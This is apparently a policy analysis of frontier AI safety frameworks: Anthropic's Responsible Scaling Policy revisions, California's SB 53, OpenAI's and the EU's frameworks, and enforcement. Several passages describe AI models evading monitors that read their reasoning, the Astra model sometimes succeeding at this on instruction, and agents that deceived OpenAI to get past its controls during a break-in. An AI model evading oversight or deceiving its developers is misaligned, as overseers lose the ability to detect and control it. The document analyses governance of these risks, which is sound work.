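The higher thresholds had much heavier consequences. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, for instance, version 2.2 required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which would protect the model's weights from the intelligence services of hostile states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach such protection within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting Anthropic's models so tightly that the effect would be similar. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would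 cross the thresholds in that time.

Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track. The pressure follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards that a crossing would require, and *L* the loss the company expects to suffer if it goes without them and the model turns out to be dangerous. Declaring a crossing is in the company's interest only if

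$$pL > C, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose *L* is $500 million for Larkfield. If a crossing requires a filter that costs $10 million, Larkfield should declare one as soon as *p* passes 2%. If it requires a year's pause that costs $400 million, Larkfield should wait until *p* passes 80%. Suppose also that the tests are so ambiguous that an honest engineer could put *p* anywhere between 10% and 60%. On the same evidence, and without anyone lying, Larkfield will declare a crossing if it requires the filter and deny one if it requires the pause.

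The stricter rule can therefore give less protection. Even if the pause would remove all of the risk and the filter only 70%, Larkfield applies the filter and never pauses, so the stricter rule removes none of the risk.

Anthropic's record fits this pattern up to a point. It was able to meet the ASL-3 standard, and it resolved its doubts about biology in favour of caution. OpenAI's cautious High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex and its apparent failure to rate the July research model Critical also fit the pattern, but its Critical rating for Astra doesn't. Karnofsky's account comes from the person who led the rewrite, and he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable findings. So there is good evidence of the pressure, but no evidence that it produced a false result.

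The pressure arises because the same party decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and bears the consequences if it has. Lowering *C* is one way to relieve that pressure. The argument also supports letting someone who doesn't bear those consequences make the decision, a remedy that Anthropic mostly didn't choose.

### Version 3.0

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares versions 2.2 and 3 for three dangers, though the thresholds don't match exactly because Anthropic reworded them. The details of version 3 come from the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

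| If AI can... | Version 2.2 required | Anthropic's own plan in version 3 | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| Help expert teams develop new weapons of this kind | Probably ASL-4 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, with security near RAND's level 4 |
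| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Security research, full logs of AI development, tests of Claude's behaviour, and published reports | Security near RAND's level 4, and protection against the company's own staff |

RAND, a research institute, grades security on a five-level scale, and level 4 is roughly what Anthropic had meant by ASL-4 security. The last column also includes the insiders whom Anthropic excluded in May 2025. Anthropic recommends that companies at this level guard against even their own chief executives, but says it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations on its own.

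A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists more specific goals with dates. They aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways past its weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. The goal was demanding and the result measurable, although Anthropic made the comparison itself. Another goal was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, which the company did within six weeks.

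Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must estimate the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. This partly preserves the old exception, which would have required Anthropic to justify relaxing its safeguards.

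Outside review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for speeding up AI research, and Anthropic must have cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Karnofsky explains that few suitable reviewers exist, and that a reviewer would have great power to criticise the company using confidential information that it couldn't discuss in reply. He concedes that the requirement should ideally start earlier, and attributes the later start partly to a lack of time.

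Anthropic kept some promises that depend on competitors. It will delay development if it has "clear evidence" that it is well ahead with a highly capable model and can't yet show that the risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk, it will match their safeguards, and delay its own models until it has done so. A company could avoid either duty by judging the evidence insufficient. Karnofsky expects little benefit or harm from this part of the policy and describes it as a signal of intentions.

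Anthropic's policy is clearer than OpenAI's framework about who interprets it. Anthropic names a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides what the policy means when its wording is in doubt. The officer is an Anthropic employee, so the interpretation isn't independent.

### The case for the change and the objections

Anthropic's official reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Han and colleagues' race model gives this some support, since a developer that takes precautions alone usually loses. But Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to slow down together, because he thinks some companies would treat a rival's pause purely as an opportunity.

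The second reason is honesty. Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading AI company would pause for long because of a policy like this, and would rather Anthropic admit this than wait until the promise becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 is a partial counterexample.

Many people had believed the promise. The critic who commented on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. The critic called the change a "meaningful breaking of a promise". Some people had based their own plans on the promise. When the critic warned that China would steal the weights of any very powerful American model, people replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible.

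Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, one of the employees in question, answered that the policy had clearly stated when the company would pause, and that the company had since changed the policy. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then invokes a clause that lets it change its privacy policy, and shares them. The comparison is a good one, because although Anthropic's policy always allowed revisions and the company didn't break its rule, a promise that can be withdrawn at will gives little protection to those who rely on it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave.

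Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. This worries them less than it does others, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the third. They also value the Risk Reports, since no other leading company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it already had.

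They still have substantial objections. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to cut from its reports. They argue that it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should also be campaigning harder for it. They conclude that the result depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and on whether rivals use it as an excuse.

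Rivals have weakened their frameworks since then. Google DeepMind narrowed its rule on retesting in April 2026, and xAI dropped its numerical limits in June. Neither is known to have cited Anthropic, and OpenAI had added a competitor clause in April 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of the weakening Anthropic caused.

Karnofsky's argument for version 3.0 is strongest for ASL-4, which Anthropic couldn't reach without pausing. It is weaker for the safety targets that Anthropic describes as achievable, yet the company no longer promises to delay its models to meet any of its own targets. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it broke its unilateral commitments. The company could have retained a promise to hold back models until it met those commitments, which would have been much less burdensome than the old promise.

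### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not demanded an outside review for the August Risk Report. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees, whereas it previously had to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance.

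The most important changes concern the threshold for speeding up AI research. Version 3.0 defined it as compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that the pace of progress itself has to double, which is harder because twice the effort doesn't usually bring twice the results. In Anthropic's example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

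In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. This is sensible because the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress. But the change took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the August Risk Report's cutoff date for covering Anthropic's models.

In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress instead of 81-fold, a difference nobody can measure reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most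 of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. This is what Karnofsky's argument would predict. Such a finding could have stopped the company's work under version 2.2, but under version 3.4 it mostly commits Anthropic to projects it had already planned, and Anthropic made the finding while the evidence was still uncertain. Anthropic may also have announced it for legal reasons, since a company that hides a material fact from investors can face lawsuits regardless of its safety policy.

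The finding may not make outside review compulsory, because that requirement depends on Anthropic having a highly capable model. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold as a company without yet having a model that does. It says it is still evaluating the implications.

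Voluntary review has already proved useful. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the first report, from February, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text. These reviews are limited because Anthropic can remove confidential material from them. For example, METR couldn't publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, on which the November finding rests.

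### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is the clearest case of the company holding back a product for safety, but its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the restriction.

Version 3.1, in force that month, had no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 had none either, and listed cyber operations only as a danger under "ongoing assessment", for which Anthropic would consider releasing models in stages or to limited groups. Version 3.0 removed this listing without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided that cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave them out of the main risks.

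The policy may still have helped indirectly, by giving the company years of practice at deciding who should have access to what. Version 3.1 also states that Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. But this leaves caution to Anthropic's discretion, and the company could have opened the model to everyone the next day without breaching any of the policy's thresholds.

### Releases since version 3.0

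No release has clearly become riskier because of version 3.0. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and there is no public evidence of serious harm that the old policy would have prevented. In the August report, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but more capable models could account for the increase under any policy.

Version 2.2 of the policy was more likely to have blocked Mythos 5.2 than any other release. It required Anthropic to treat a model as past a threshold unless the company could show otherwise, and an assessment that Anthropic called uncertain might not have been enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic would have needed security against state-level thieves, which Karnofsky thought it could not achieve without a pause. Releasing the model without that security would add the risk that a hostile government steals it. But it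 is far from certain that version 2.2 would have prevented the release, because Anthropic could have used the exception for competitors, changed the rule, or found that the model did not reach the threshold.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks the company must slow down enough to proceed safely.

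Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic held back its models anyway, and did so alone. That weakens its claim that one company can't usefully stop alone, though pausing releases loses less ground than pausing development. The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have contained the risk and it hasn't yet matched their safeguards. The first would be hard to show with OpenAI and Google so close behind, and the second would require strong evidence about those companies' safeguards. Under version 2.2, outsiders could have asked whether ASL-4 security was in place before Anthropic resumed, but version 3.4 doesn't set that condition.

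## California and the European Union: company-written rules made binding

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without breaking the law because the promise was part of a voluntary policy. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has required the largest developers to follow a safety framework they write themselves. The European Union also lets companies write their own frameworks, but its Code of Practice specifies much more of what a framework must contain.

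### What SB 53 requires

The main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

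California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use, but doesn't specify how low a threshold should be or how well a safeguard should work. A company that says it occasionally uses outside assessors has arguably met the requirement on that subject.

The act also requires companies to report on what they do:

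- By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but the company can choose another reasonable schedule.
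- It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
- It must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and it can't punish them for reporting serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The July break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these, so it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. That condition appears to be met, because OpenAI built its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, but the company could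 still dispute the others.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The California State Assembly analysis lists that exemption among the bill's late amendments.

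The good-faith exemption could protect a company that reads an unclear rule narrowly and then announces that it has complied, but the exemption covers only statements. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation with no such exemption, so a company could be liable for breaking a rule it sincerely believed it had kept. This makes it risky for a company to rely on a generous reading of its own wording, at least if the Attorney General is willing to sue.

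### Larkfield under SB 53

If Larkfield were big enough for SB 53 to apply, the act would do more to address its decision to report twelve break-ins as nine than its other four convenient decisions. The count of nine could be a materially misleading statement because it leaves out the three break-ins with the restarted tool. Larkfield would probably be safe if it published all twelve and explained why it had discounted three.

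A court could now also decide what "well-defended" means, which it could not do when Larkfield's framework was purely voluntary. Larkfield would still choose the wording, though, and the state would find vaguer wording harder to enforce.

Larkfield would have to publish a transparency report for L4.5 if it had "substantially modified" L4, but it describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. The same problem would arise with the upgraded Gemini Deep Think, which Google released six weeks after the act took effect. Calling a release "experimental" wouldn't avoid the reporting requirement, because California counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

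The act would do little about the filter that hired attackers got past on the eleventh day, because Larkfield decides what protection is adequate. It also wouldn't stop Larkfield from raising its limit from ten break-ins to fifteen. A company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, so Larkfield could change the limit a week before launch and explain the change three weeks after launch.

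### A fine worth 13 minutes of revenue

Only California's Attorney General can sue for these violations. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. The late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). The quarter had 92 days, so OpenAI's revenue per minute was

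$$\frac{\$10{,}000{,}000{,}000}{92 \times 24 \times 60} \approx \$75{,}500$$

At that rate, OpenAI earns $1 million in about 13 minutes and the original $10 million in a little over two hours.

Revenue doesn't show how much OpenAI can afford to pay, because the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. A more useful comparison is between the fine and what a company gains by breaking a rule. If delaying a model for a week to finish its safeguards cost OpenAI 1% of that week's revenue, or about $7.6 million, the state would have to prove at least eight violations, and get the maximum fine for each, before the delay became cheaper than the fines. If the state had only a 50% chance of catching and proving each violation, OpenAI would have to commit sixteen before the expected fines exceeded the cost of the delay.

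The act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company omits three required results from each of three models' reports, that might count as three violations or nine. Even the penalties for nine would total less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue.

A public finding that a company broke its safety rules could worry customers and investors, and a lawsuit could expose internal documents. These consequences may deter a company more than the fine does, but they depend on somebody discovering the violation. California has no inspectors with powers like those of US meat inspectors. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but the act doesn't authorize it to enter a company or test its models. The protected employees are therefore an important source of evidence.

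### Anthropic's compliance framework

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the act's requirements. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document and said the policy might go beyond the law or differ from it.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Anthropic's framework under SB 53 |
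| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage, automated AI research | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control |
| Consequences of reaching a threshold | Some specific ones, such as keeping ASL-3 protections for weapons risks | Risk tiers with no binding safeguards attached, according to Gallagher |

The compliance framework covers more dangers than Anthropic's voluntary policy, including cyberattacks, which the company left out of the voluntary policy even as it was restricting Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. But the framework's legally binding promises are vague, unlike the detailed but nonbinding ones in the voluntary policy. Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" and argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the company designed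 it to be easy to pass.

Gallagher's criticism is fair, but keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the legal framework may have helped Anthropic less than it seems. If the policy had been the legal framework, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, provided it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. It published both anyway. When it released the compliance framework, Anthropic had written that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That was accurate in that the law discourages companies from abandoning commitments quietly, but it still lets them do so openly.

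The separation protects Anthropic from liability for ordinary breaches of its voluntary policy. When it finished a round of tests three days late under the first version of that policy, it merely admitted the lapse. If the policy were its legal framework, a similar lapse today could bring a fine. The law still applies to what Anthropic says about the policy, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer tells people about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore break the law by claiming to have followed the policy when it had materially departed from it.

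Anthropic has already revised the compliance framework three times, according to the changelog reproduced in *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes in companies' safety frameworks. On 2 March, six days after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic changed the risk tiers in all four of the framework's categories. Its stated reason, "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", could describe almost any change. When the researchers collected the documents, the portal hosting the framework no longer had the earlier versions, so readers there could see that the tiers had changed but couldn't compare the old and new wording.

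Stelling and colleagues had asked for published logs of changes and the reasons for them. SB 53 requires a justification but doesn't require a company to keep old versions available. Without the old version, readers can't see what changed or judge whether the justification is adequate.

On 8 July, Anthropic adopted a new definition of the AI research threshold in its voluntary policy. On 24 July, it revised the compliance framework to match. The new definition may well be better, but Anthropic changed a legally binding threshold to follow a voluntary one.

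### OpenAI's framework and the missing tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, serves as the company's legal framework in California and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

The new framework is broader in some ways. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. It also covers cyberattacks and weapons, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control.

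OpenAI's framework defines risk tiers for only three of its four categories. It has none for manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with manipulation than testing beforehand. OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Forlini therefore overstates the commitment in reporting that OpenAI must assign each new model a tier from one to three in all four categories.

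Those loss-of-control tiers are based on both a model's ability and its deceptiveness. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. A Tier 2 model performs at about expert level and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out its escape from human control.

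In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, but did not explain why the tiers were missing. It pointed to its system cards, repeated that the Preparedness Framework was its foundation, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements.

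OpenAI did not publish Astra's tier for cyberattacks, but readers can work it out, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework and its definition of Tier 3 is almost identical to its definition of Critical. For manipulation, OpenAI has no tier to publish.

The lack of a rating for loss of control is harder to excuse. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess this risk, so readers can't infer a rating from it. The OpenAI system card for Astra has long sections on alignment and on whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning, and it includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But this evidence doesn't clearly place Astra in one tier. Astra sometimes succeeded when told to evade OpenAI's monitors, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as the reliable evasion described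 in Tier 2.

OpenAI could argue that it promised to publish only "details" of its assessments, which the system card contains. But it also says it records the results in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires it to publish. If OpenAI assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier, a fair summary of the results could hardly omit it. If it didn't, it needs to explain how it could "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting the risk, as it said it would. The Midas Project therefore has a good case on loss of control, though a court might accept that a summary needn't include an exploratory tier.

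The missing tiers probably added little direct risk. OpenAI commits only to "appropriate" mitigations, not the tier-specific ones Forlini's article describes, so naming a tier wouldn't have triggered any particular safeguard. Publishing the tiers would mainly have let outsiders compare OpenAI's conclusions with its evidence.

### Whether legal force led companies to promise less

The timing suggests that SB 53 led companies to promise less. The law sets almost no minimum for what a company must promise, but penalises it for breaking the promises it makes, so a cautious lawyer would recommend promising very little. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document for legal purposes. OpenAI named a legal framework that lacks the disputed rule three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. xAI initially complied by using its existing framework, which included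 a numerical limit on dishonesty, but removed its numerical limits after six months.

Other evidence suggests that companies weakened their promises for reasons other than legal liability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were already weakening theirs in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because of competition and the pressure the promise put on its findings. Legal liability can't easily explain that decision, since the promise was already outside the legal framework.

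If a $1 million fine is too small to make OpenAI keep a promise, it is probably also too small to make OpenAI withdraw one. OpenAI would more plausibly withdraw a promise because it feared a public finding, or other lawsuits that cite one.

The legal frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI are probably weaker than they would have been if SB 53 had attached penalties only to a fixed list of duties. This mainly limits what the state can enforce. There is less reason to think the act weakened the companies' practices, because both kept their voluntary policies in use and no one has shown that either removed a safeguard because of the act.

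A minimum standard would change the lawyer's advice, because a company couldn't reduce its liability by promising less than the minimum. It would also bring back the difficulty of writing good rules for a technology that changes every few months.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet those duties by following the Code of Practice, which they sign voluntarily. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI signed the code but that it isn't binding. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the act.

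The code is more specific than SB 53 about what a company's framework should contain. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, is based mainly on the code's safety chapter. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation and any other risks specific to the model. In such a framework, the company defines risk tiers, describes the safeguards required at each, explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and estimates when its models may reach higher tiers (METR, 2025).

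If Larkfield followed this approach, it would have to state which protections apply once L4 can break into a corporate network. It would also have to forecast when a later model might reach the next tier, which would make a last-minute change to the threshold easier to notice. Larkfield would still choose the thresholds and decide how much risk to accept.

The code also calls for frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", a standard that SB 53 lacks. If one company shows that a stronger safeguard is practical, a regulator could ask why the others haven't adopted it. Stelling and colleagues found that combining the best existing provisions would triple the median framework's score, so under a strict reading of "state-of-the-art", many companies could have to improve their frameworks substantially. The phrase is vague, but under the code a regulator can challenge a company's interpretation of it.

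In the EU, the regulator is the European Commission, acting through its AI Office. Signatories give the office their full framework and a report on each covered model, while the public may see only a summary. This is better than no outside reader, but it makes the public version harder to judge. OpenAI's public summary doesn't specify safeguards for each tier, and outsiders can't tell whether the full version does.

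OpenAI also commits to consider updating its European model reports every six months. It will do so sooner if it has good reason to think the basis for accepting a risk no longer holds, for example because further training has changed the model's abilities. It can skip the six-monthly update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI releases models so quickly that this exception may often apply.

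The European rules also have gaps. LawAI points out that the AI Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, the products built on models, rather than the models themselves. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, but the guidelines aren't binding, so a company could contest that reading.

The EU's potential fines are much larger than California's. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue, while California's maximum fine equals 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the act, but not for breaching the code alone. It doesn't appear to have announced any such fine by early December,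 so nobody yet knows how strictly it will interpret a company's framework.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law. Gallagher notes that it also requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's signing announcement in December 2025, the act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

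CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states have passed modest laws that mirror what the industry already does, while the most demanding bills have failed. Even the modest laws may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws without requiring companies to have safety frameworks.

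Some companies have asked for governments to have stronger powers than these states have. Anthropic has proposed letting governments block dangerous models, with fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty when a company violates its own framework, but it can't stop the company from releasing a model.

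### Evaluators inside the companies

SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but it doesn't require the developer to involve any. Outside checking therefore depends mostly on the companies' consent. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic has a third party review its compliance with the main procedural commitments each year, as Williams and Freund describe. That review can show whether Anthropic published a report on time, but not necessarily whether the report's conclusion was right.

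In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

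Evaluator access is an improvement on reading system cards from outside. An evaluator with enough access could find out whether OpenAI had privately assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier, or whether Anthropic's estimate of AI progress left out inconvenient data. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning after seeing confidential material, so access doesn't necessarily make reviewers reluctant to speak out.

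Limits on publication could still make evaluations less useful. A narrow redaction may protect a trade secret and also hide the one number readers need, as happened with the forecasts in Anthropic's Risk Report. A delay may be harmless for a general study but would defeat the purpose of a warning about a model due for release next week. Evaluations would lose less of their value if evaluators could disclose that they disagree with a redaction or that the company asked for a delay.

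SB 53 does not require Anthropic to admit METR staff. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't turn them away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the nuclear inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also rest on a legal duty to admit inspectors. A government could not easily extend Anthropic's arrangement with METR to every developer at once because, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, no established body of certified assessors exists yet.

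### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 for breaking a safety framework appears to have been made public. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is the state's most serious action against an AI developer's safety practices, but a court could decide whether the break-in was foreseeable without interpreting OpenAI's framework.

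The lack of fines doesn't show that companies have complied, because the act has been in force for less than a year, investigations take time, and the state may prefer to begin with a case where somebody was harmed. Because there have been no fines, no court has yet ruled on words such as "appropriate" or "where practicable" in a safety framework, so companies can't be sure how much leeway those words give them.

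Under SB 53, the first official figures are due from 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will report on the warnings received from employees. Both must anonymise and combine the information, so the public may learn how many incidents were reported but not which companies reported them.

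## Responsible Care: what happened when chemical firms regulated themselves

Nobody can yet measure whether AI companies' promises have made their models less dangerous, but economists have measured something similar in the American chemical industry. Roughly 150 firms signed a voluntary code called Responsible Care, and well over a thousand did not. Chemical plants must by law report their toxic emissions and serious accidents, so researchers could compare the signatories with the other firms. The signatories polluted no less than similar firms, and perhaps more, although they may have had fewer accidents in the early years.

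### A code written after Bhopal

In 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A leak at one of the company's American plants followed. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that in the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. An accident at one firm therefore hurt the reputation of other firms, including careful ones.

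The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Firms had to adopt the code to belong to the association. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose such codes in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry rather than on the firm at fault.

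King and Lenox describe the industry's reputation as a kind of commons, like a fishing ground that any one boat can ruin for the rest. But a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, whether or not its members change what they do, while fishermen have to catch fewer fish.

Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one firm's accident harmed other chemical firms more after the industry's crisis, and that this harm decreased once the programme existed.

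### What members promised

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. They covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, customers and the neighbouring community. Nearly all of them concerned what a firm should do and whom it should employ, and none set a pollution or safety target that a firm had to meet.

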